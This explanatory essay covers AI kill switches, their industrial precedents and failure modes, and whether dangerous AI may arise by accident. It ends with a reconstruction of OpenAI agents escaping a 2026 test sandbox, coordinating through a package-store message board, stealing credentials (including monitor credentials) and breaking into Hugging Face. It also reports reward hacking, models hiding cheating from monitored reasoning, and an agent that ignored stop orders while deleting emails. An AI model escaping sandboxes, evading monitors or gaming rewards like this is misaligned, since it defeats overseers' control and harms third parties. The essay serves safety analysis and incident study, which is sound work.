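# Kill switches for advanced AI: how they are designed, how they fail, and whether dangerous AI may arise by accident

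## What an AI kill switch is and what switching off a model involves

A kill switch for artificial intelligence (AI) is any mechanism that stops an AI system quickly in an emergency, whether triggered by a person or an automatic rule. Kill switches range from simply pulling out a cable to elaborate designs such as a chip that works only while it keeps receiving a permit. Railways, escalators and chemical plants have long had emergency stops. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, calls the AI version "more of an aspiration than a reality".

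The idea of a kill switch is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) asked what would happen to people if machines came to think better than they do. He said people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. Turing made the remark in passing and did not ask whether anyone would manage to turn off the power in time. Another passage bears more directly on why people would want a switch. Turing granted that a computer does only what people order it to do, but said they need not know what their orders will lead to, any more than someone planting a seed needs to understand germination. A machine can therefore follow its program exactly and still do something nobody foresaw.

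In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers to worries about superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task.

Kill switches became a practical question in 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in July, AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages) escaped from a test at the company OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By September, the heads of rival AI companies were backing calls to slow down, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic had suggested making kill switches mandatory, and an AI Kill Switch Act was before the US Congress.

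### The industrial pattern

Nitzberg describes the factory version as one big switch that shuts off all the machines. Refineries and chemical plants need a more careful shutdown, which engineers call a safety instrumented system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) takes this system as the precedent for AI. The standard for the process industries, as given in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, defines it as any combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. A sensor measures, say, the pressure in a vessel. The logic solver, a controller separate from the one that runs the plant, compares the reading with a limit. If the pressure is over the limit, the logic solver triggers the final element, usually a valve that closes quickly.

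*Control systems*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out what makes such a system trustworthy. The protective system should be independent enough of the ordinary controls that one fault cannot disable both, and designers have to consider shared power supplies, wiring routes and even maintenance procedures. Simple technology is better than complex. After a trip (an automatic shutdown), the system should not reset itself unless there is a good case for it.

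The guidance also separates passive measures, such as removing power, from active ones, such as injecting a chemical that slows the reaction. Active measures depend on pumps and electricity still working in an emergency. Many plants are therefore designed so that, as Perez explains, losing power or signal moves the process towards the safe state. This is called a failsafe, and it does not rely on the part that failed. Nitzberg proposes a similar design for AI, in which each data-centre chip would stop operating unless it received a keep-alive signal every minute.

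The comparison fits the shutdown itself less well. A running chemical process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so stopping it abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore have to shut the plant down in a set order. Ending a computer program is usually harmless to the machine it runs on, but an AI system may have other work in progress elsewhere.

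### What there is to switch off

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and runs it, which engineers call inference. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company may run thousands of instances from the same weights at once.

In an agent, the model produces only text or other output, and a further layer, an ordinary program, turns that output into action. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email produces a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account. That program uses credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts and tools. All of this runs on chips and electricity.

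An operator can interrupt the system at any of these places. Ending one instance leaves the others running. Cancelling an agent's credentials stops its output from having any effect, though the model keeps producing it. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto quoted in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), describes the basic method as denying the agent the computing power it needs. This can also be narrow or broad, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, because disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre. Choosing among these levels is itself a design problem.

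Deleting a model's weights is a poor emergency measure. A running instance has already loaded a copy into the chips' memory, so erasing the file on disk does not stop it. Anyone with another copy of the weights and enough chips can also start the model again.

A small accident in February 2026 illustrates the differences. Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, had an agent called OpenClaw running on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. It started deleting emails anyway, and continued after Yue ordered it to stop twice, in different words. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

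Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her original instruction during "context compaction", when the software shortens its record of a long session to make room. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

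Killing the processes stopped the running agent but left the model's weights intact, so Yue or anyone else with access could have started the model again a minute later. It also didn't restore the deleted emails, which could be recovered only from a backup or the mail service's bin, if at all. If the agent had scheduled a bank payment for the next morning, the payment would still have gone out. Perez argues that a clean stop has to find and close each of these scheduled tasks and sent instructions. At a larger scale, that can be most of the work. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and their capacity returns only over days.

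### Noticing, deciding and cutting

Any AI kill switch has counterparts to a chemical plant's sensor, logic solver and valve: something to detect the trouble, someone or something to decide to stop, and something to carry out the shutdown. Yue noticed the trouble and decided to stop almost at once, but her first attempts at the shutdown failed because she sent the order as a message to the agent, which was what had gone wrong. The plant engineers' rule about independence exists to prevent this mistake.

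Detecting misbehaviour is often the weak part. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reports an Anthropic test with 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The designers meant these attacks to be difficult, so the figures don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour goes undetected. But even a flawless cut-off that relied on this monitoring would not have been triggered by half of the attacks.

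People can fail to order a stop even when the danger is in plain view. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Trained staff do better, though perhaps by less than one would hope. HSE says the typical assumption is that an operator called on to act will fail to do so correctly one time in ten, and that very careful design and training might at best reduce this to one in a hundred. The wrong person can also give the order. In another case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

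A shutdown mechanism can itself be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The three parts work in series, so the switch fails if any one of them fails. If each part works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the switch works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or about 73%. Independence is a generous assumption. If the monitoring and the stop command run on the same servers, one fault or intruder can disable both, even if each part scores well on its own.

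### Cutting from outside, or an AI that accepts the stop

Yue's typed orders worked only if the agent complied, whereas killing the processes did not depend on the agent. Most disagreements about AI kill switches concern this difference.

The argument for stopping a model from outside is that it acts on the world through ordinary software. An operator can revoke a credential, close an account or sever a connection, which Perez says will stop the program "whatever the model produces". One existing product of this kind is the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It blocks an agent's credentials and can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Scribner quotes the company as promising that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a seller's claim about its own product.

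The other approach is to train or design the AI to stop when told and to leave the means of stopping it alone. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns ordinary agent tasks into tests of whether models comply with shutdown, starts from the premise that this matters more as agents become more capable. An outside cut works only if the operator still holds the controls when the time comes. A train, in Perez's comparison, resists stopping only through momentum, but Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would have thought of the off switch in advance and taken steps against it. It would not need a will to live to do this, only an objective that it would fail to achieve if someone turned it off.

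How strongly Russell's argument applies to a system depends a good deal on what that system can access. A model's output resisting shutdown has no effect until a program executes it, so an agent that cannot copy itself or open new accounts has few ways to resist. When an agent has broad permissions and more ability, the operator relies more on its willingness to stop. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent, because instructions and training cannot reliably enforce one. Putting such controls first seems right for present systems, but it offers less reassurance about a system clever enough to get around controls that its designers thought were out of reach.

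### Whether "switch" is the right word

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers switching off an AI locally "technically trivial". "You literally unplug a cable," he told Hall. He thinks such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but that doing the same globally would be almost impossible.

Others object to the term "kill switch". Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the idea of a single switch oversimplifies a web of interconnected technologies. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks companies "have no prayer" unless they have the right policies in place beforehand.

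Part of the disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind. Vermeer is talking about one system on machines whose location the operator knows, while Baker is talking about many connected systems. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS, quoted by RTL Today, holds that nobody can switch off AI as a whole, but that you can shut down a specific system if you control the machines and services it depends on.

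Kahana seems to be right that making the cut is not the hard part. The escalator, for example, had a working button. Vermeer himself does not expect a working switch to settle much, since shutting a system down can hurt a company's operations and competitive position, and "the incentives are just not aligned" for a company to use one. Papernot expects the disruption to grow as businesses and public institutions hand more of their daily work to AI. Taking away its computing power will then stop their legitimate work too, which could make this the hardest kind of shutdown to justify even though it is the simplest to carry out.

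## Whether dangerous AI is more likely to arise by accident than by design

The builders of a kill switch must decide when it has to be ready and what it should monitor, and both depend on how a dangerous system would arise. A deliberate project has a location, a schedule and people in charge, who can plan a switch from the start. But some people believe superintelligence is more likely to emerge unintentionally than by design. If so, a switch could be needed before anyone had thought of installing one.

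"By accident" can mean at least four things. A network or a collection of programs might become intelligent without anyone intending it. Developers might aim for a stronger AI and produce a dangerous ability sooner than they expected. They might get the ability they wanted, but in a system that pursues goals they did not choose. Or separate systems might together do something that none of them was built to do. The strength of the evidence varies widely among these claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

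### What counts as an accident

In a common definition, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and so might close its eyes. Because the definition assumes a designer with a task in mind, it covers a system that ends up with the wrong goals but hardly fits a network that becomes intelligent without a designer.

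Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual division into accidents and misuse is too narrow, because it considers only whether a system malfunctioned or a person abused it in the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also examine the competition and incentives that made that step likely. For example, if a company cuts its testing short because a rival is about to release a model, and its own model then malfunctions, calling this an accident leaves out most of the explanation.

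In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made an early attempt to classify the ways AI can become dangerous. He sorts systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by the cause: people's deliberate acts, people's mistakes, the system's surroundings, or changes the system made to itself. The eight combinations cover cases such as a tester sabotaging unfinished software and a cosmic ray flipping the one bit that keeps a system friendly.

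Yampolskiy calls the film plot, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, "probably the least likely path", but the paper mainly argues that the most important problem is AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose. A person who sets out to build a dangerous system can put every other kind of fault into it, so Yampolskiy expects such systems to be the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which Yampolskiy later co-wrote, lists deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and effects of the surroundings as much more likely causes than self-awareness. The taxonomy gives no probability for any of the paths, and it ranks deliberate design first by how bad the result would be, not by how often it would happen.

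### A network that becomes intelligent by itself

The best-known version of this idea comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including the possibility that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up".

Vinge's suggestion that a computer network could become intelligent by accident depends on two premises. The first is that intelligence follows from connecting enough computing power, whatever the parts are used for. The second is that people will connect that much of it for other reasons, without recognising what they are making. Vinge had some grounds for the second premise. Better networks and interfaces were already extending what people could do with their minds, and he thought their developers mostly did not see the work that way.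 For the first premise he had little beyond loose analogies with the origins of life. He also granted that if computers turned out to be far weaker than brains, no such intelligence would arise.

The internet has since grown enormously, and no part of it has shown general intelligence merely by being large. This counts against the premise but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how much connection general intelligence would require.

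Brian Tomasik reached a more modest view through cognitive science. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik recalls dismissing narrow AI (programs that each do one kind of task) as "just a bunch of hacks". Then he learned that the brain also consists of parts whose algorithms look simple when examined closely. He concluded that broad AI could come from a lot of narrow work plus "stitching the parts together in the right ways". This is a good reason to expect ordinary engineering to produce general ability. But someone would have to combine the parts, and would presumably know they were doing so. Tomasik also expects progress to come in small steps spread across society, which would give people some time to notice.

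The history of capable AI fits less well with the idea that intelligence arises spontaneously. The broadly capable models of recent years came from deliberate, expensive training runs on thousands of specialised chips. The leading companies also state their aims openly. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs later that year.

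If one of these companies builds a superintelligence, it will have done so deliberately, but the superintelligence could still arrive when nobody expects it. Vinge thought the triggering event would probably come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", who might have been "just tweaking some parameters".

### A dangerous ability that arrives early

Developers train a model to be better in general, and particular abilities follow. If nobody can predict which model will bring which ability, a dangerous one may appear before the precautions for it are in place. Most of the debate has been about whether these abilities can be predicted.

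In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, where the score jumped.

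Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. A test that accepts only a fully correct answer scores the model at *p*⁵. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

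Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and that this pattern persisted under smoother scoring. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that training small models a little on a task made the ability to do it appear earlier. From this they could sometimes predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

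Whether the underlying skill grew smoothly is secondary for someone planning a kill switch. An attack on a computer either succeeds or fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that corresponds to harm. Smooth growth helps only if someone measured the right skill beforehand and knew what level would be dangerous.

The best recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had not specifically trained it for these tasks. The ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The company's testers worried most about the model's ability to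 turn software flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates how early this was. The research group combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits (working attacks on known flaws). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

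All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the jump, because ExploitBench, one of the tests that contributed most to it, gives partial credit for each of sixteen capabilities on the way to running any code the attacker chooses.

There are good reasons not to make too much of the seven months, including that the trend line covers little more than a year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had tracked these abilities since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field "already rapidly improving". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's greater size and the time that had passed, though he thinks the renewed ability to increase size was itself close to a break.

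The gain was also much clearer for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported far more serious flaws in the months after its release, but Epoch AI points out that they were also spending far more to find them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

So the kind of ability was no surprise, and experts were already testing for it, but the forecast date was wrong by enough to matter. If an operator had trusted the trend and scheduled a switch for three months before that date, it would almost certainly have come too late, on Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic doesn't rule out larger surprises. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its analysis, that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

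### The intended ability with goals nobody chose

Recent models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the task or the scoring program has a flaw, the model can get a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. The worry is that enough reward hacking during training could produce a capable system that pursues the score, or something close to it, at the expense of what people wanted.

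Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent earns 10 points if it breaks the rule and 4 on average if it follows it, and loses 20 if caught. If the probability of getting caught is *p*, breaking the rule earns more on average when 10 − 20*p* is greater than 4, which happens when the monitor catches fewer than 30% of violations. A monitor that catches half of them discourages violations at first. But if further training also makes the agent better at evasion, and the monitor then catches only 20%, breaking the rule earns 6 points on average, compared with 4 for following it. Training then encourages violations, even though nobody has changed the rules or the penalty.

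Baum doubts that separate training in good behaviour will fix this. If a model can distinguish that training from ordinary tasks, it can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

There is evidence that training teaches models things nobody intended. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month that spring, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

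Anthropic also found that, because of misconfigured environments, it had accidentally trained some models on the reasoning they write before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Google has since estimated the effect of such training from a small run separate from any production model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which the scoring could see the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks in which the reasoning didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair measure of how much the model cheated, unmentioned cheating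 became about four times as frequent. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring could not see the reasoning, so training on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

Google's run shows that training on a model's reasoning, which Anthropic did by accident, can make the model's misbehaviour harder to see even as it increases. The run does not show a model acquiring a dangerous goal, but a switch designer may find this narrower result just as awkward.

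Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that they knew a model could cheat in. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that the model cheated 37% of the time on some tasks, and 97% of the time when the tasks were impossible to do honestly. Yet an automated audit rated the model's general behaviour slightly better than before. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said the model would also carry out nearly all the steps of OpenAI's July incident in a simulation.

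Models trained in the ordinary way have also done real harm. After the July incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Each time, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

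"Goals" may be too strong a word for this. The deliberately spoiled model sought reward only within the task at hand and behaved fairly normally elsewhere. Mowshowitz also notes that such behaviour has so far set in gradually during training, which leaves time to go back to an earlier version. Both points are fair about present systems, but they are less reassuring about agents that work on one task for days, because an agent can do a great deal of damage within a single task.

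"Accident" may also be the wrong word. Developers know that flawed environments reward cheating, as Baum's analysis predicts. A company that keeps training with them because repairs are slow and rivals are close knowingly risks behaviour it did not choose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the word "accident" hides this kind of case.

### Separate systems that cause harm together

In one sentence of his taxonomy, Yampolskiy says that groups of AIs working together may become dangerous even if each of them is safe. This requires only that the systems respond to each other and that their owners tested them one at a time.

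The clearest example comes from finance and involves no advanced AI. On 6 May 2010, according to US market regulators, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading programs at other firms bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. While each program followed its own rule, the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the fall spread to individual shares.

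Language-model agents can interact in more varied ways than trading programs because they can write to each other. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz argues that agents that each seek reward only on their own task could end up coordinating on a larger and more dangerous project. His example is the July incident.

Still, the examples so far show harm arising from combination, not a large increase in intelligence. The programs of May 2010 were no more intelligent together than apart, and arguably less so. For a superintelligence to arise this way, the parts would need to have abilities together that none of them had alone, so this argument again relies on Vinge's unsupported premise. The idea is much stronger as an account of how people might lose control of many ordinary agents at once, since businesses are already connecting such agents.

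### Whether anyone can say "more likely"

Comparing how often dangerous AI arises by accident and by design requires a count of cases for each, and a total to divide each count by. Superintelligence has not yet arisen by either route, so neither the counts nor the totals exist. Harmful incidents with present systems seem more promising as evidence, but Anthropic's own figures show that the result depends heavily on which total is used.

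Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test or training task. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the four known break-ins, about one in every 120 million transcripts searched, and nothing else as severe. But in the AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, a later model, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

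The two rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. They measure slightly different conduct, but most of the gap arises because the models had different opportunities to misbehave. The AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, switched off its cyber safeguards and set it a hacking task, whereas in most of the 481 million transcripts the model had no chance to break into anything. Neither figure measures how often AI goes wrong by accident.

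Deliberate harm is even harder to count, because the people responsible hide it. Companies have been disclosing their accidents, at least recently, so a count of public reports will lean towards accidents. *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy to classify causes, but it collects risks described in other publications. Counting its entries would therefore measure what authors worry about rather than how often harm occurs.

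Someone would also have to decide how to classify mixed cases. If a person gives an agent a legitimate hacking test and the agent attacks a stranger's server, the person chose the task but not the target. A criminal might use a model whose skill at hacking surprised its developer. Most serious cases will probably involve both a choice and a mistake, so anyone who sorts them into only two categories can get whichever answer they prefer.

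Researchers may do better to study how training produces individual traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more or less common. This could eventually show how often a particular kind of training produces behaviour that nobody asked for, but not how that compares with the number of people who would build a dangerous system on purpose.

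Without counts, the four claims must be judged by what is known about causes. There is almost no evidence that a network will become intelligent unaided, and several rich companies are trying to achieve the same result on purpose. If superintelligence comes, somebody will very probably have been trying to build it, so the claim that it would more likely emerge unintentionally is probably false as stated.

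The claim about unchosen goals is the best supported. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations, though neither company wanted them to. When developers are trying to make safe systems, dangerous behaviour is, almost by definition, more likely to be unintended than intended. Abilities do arrive early, but on present evidence only by months. Combined systems could plausibly cause harm, though nobody has shown that combining them leads to superintelligence.

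None of this covers people who want to do harm. Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment in its own models as low, but Yampolskiy is worried about everyone else. His concern applies equally if careful developers mostly fail by accident.

### What follows for a switch

If networks could develop general intelligence on their own, kill switches would have to be in place everywhere in advance, with no one in charge of them. The switches would also have to detect general intelligence in equipment installed for other purposes. That would be hard to justify with so little evidence for the danger. The other three claims lead to more practical requirements.

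Because a dangerous ability can arrive early, the switch must be working before the training run starts. Developers can't rely on the forecast date, which may be off by 3 to 13 months, or on the date of public release, which is later still. Anything they would build into the model itself, such as a goal of being switched off, must also be ready before training. During the run, the operator needs regular tests of dangerous skills, each with a tripwire, which is a level at which training stops until people have looked at the result. Tests at the end of training are not enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic's own staff were already using it under monitoring. The 24-hour review that the company had introduced before wider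 internal use had not revealed this behaviour.

Because AI models may develop goals nobody chose, safeguards need to cover training and testing as fully as public use. The break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI happened during tests. Both companies then paused some reinforcement learning, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. For its own tests, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that looks for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Searching old transcripts is no substitute, since Anthropic didn't find the fourth break-in, from January 2026, until August.

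Such a switch should monitor what the model does, including its network connections and its use of credentials. The model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but Google's run shows that training can easily remove the incriminating parts. The audit of Anthropic's deliberately flawed model also shows that good general behaviour is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Using a kill switch during training can also teach a model to evade it. If attempts that trigger the switch earn a lower score, training will favour attempts that don't trigger it, and some of those will be violations the switch missed. This is Baum's problem with the kill switch as the monitor. Anthropic seems to have anticipated it, because it modified the monitor for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. It is probably safer to keep the switch from affecting the score at all, stop the run, and return to a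 version saved before the behaviour began, as Anthropic did in February.

When systems do harm together, a kill switch on each one may never be triggered, because each system is behaving normally when viewed alone. Someone has to monitor the environment they share. During the 2010 crash, an automatic rule at the futures exchange detected a cascade of falling prices and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The rule worked without anyone knowing which program was at fault, but it depended on all the programs trading in one place that belonged to the exchange. Agents that interact on the open internet share no such place, and it is not obvious who could pause them.

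## How OpenAI's agents got out of a test in July 2026 and how long it took to stop them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. Agents running on those models got out of the test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Staff had seen signs of trouble as early as May. The company's records show fairly precisely how late the agents were stopped.

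### From the first note to the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most tests, away from each other. They could all install software from a shared internal package store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used this store to contact each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

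On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so this took no hacking. Other agents found notes there the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

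On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. Staff opened a security incident the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents had been communicating, although responders had found this out eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new board.

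OpenAI let three outside researchers study what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

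On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that someone had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### How late the stop was

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, raises the possibility that OpenAI shut down those tests without realising what the agents were doing. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked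 Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still gaining access, finally led to a stop. Responders began ending the ExploitGym runs that afternoon. On 20 July they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found an OpenAI address. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

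| Event | Date (2026) | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, which nobody noticed | 12 May | 68 days |
| Staff see the board and forbidden internet access | about 26 May | about 54 days |
| Monitoring alert; staff let the run continue | 27 June | 22 days |
| Package store goes down | 4 July | 15 days |
| Staff open a security incident | 5 July | 14 days |
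| Agents find Hugging Face logins | 10 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 16 July | 3 days |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |

These figures need qualifying, because the runs that staff ended on 19 July were not the ones that had produced the signs in May and June, and cybersecurity testing had already halted for about two days after the incident of 5 July. That halt was probably OpenAI's best chance to stop the agents, but staff repaired the store and restarted the tests with agents that still behaved in the same way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concedes a similar misreading of the later break-in, which the company at first understood "primarily as a security issue".

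The agents had gone from running code on a single Hugging Face server to high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. At that speed, the five and a half hours between alert and stop was a long time, though it might be a respectable response to a human intruder. While OpenAI's responders investigated on 19 July, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took over an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that the stolen secrets included sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert. Chemical plant designers try to keep an alarm out of reach of whatever it monitors, and these agents had at least partly breached that separation.

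After stopping the runs, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 sections of the store that had carried messages. OpenAI reported that the related models were shut down by 23 July, but it then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do so in July.

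### Why the agents did it

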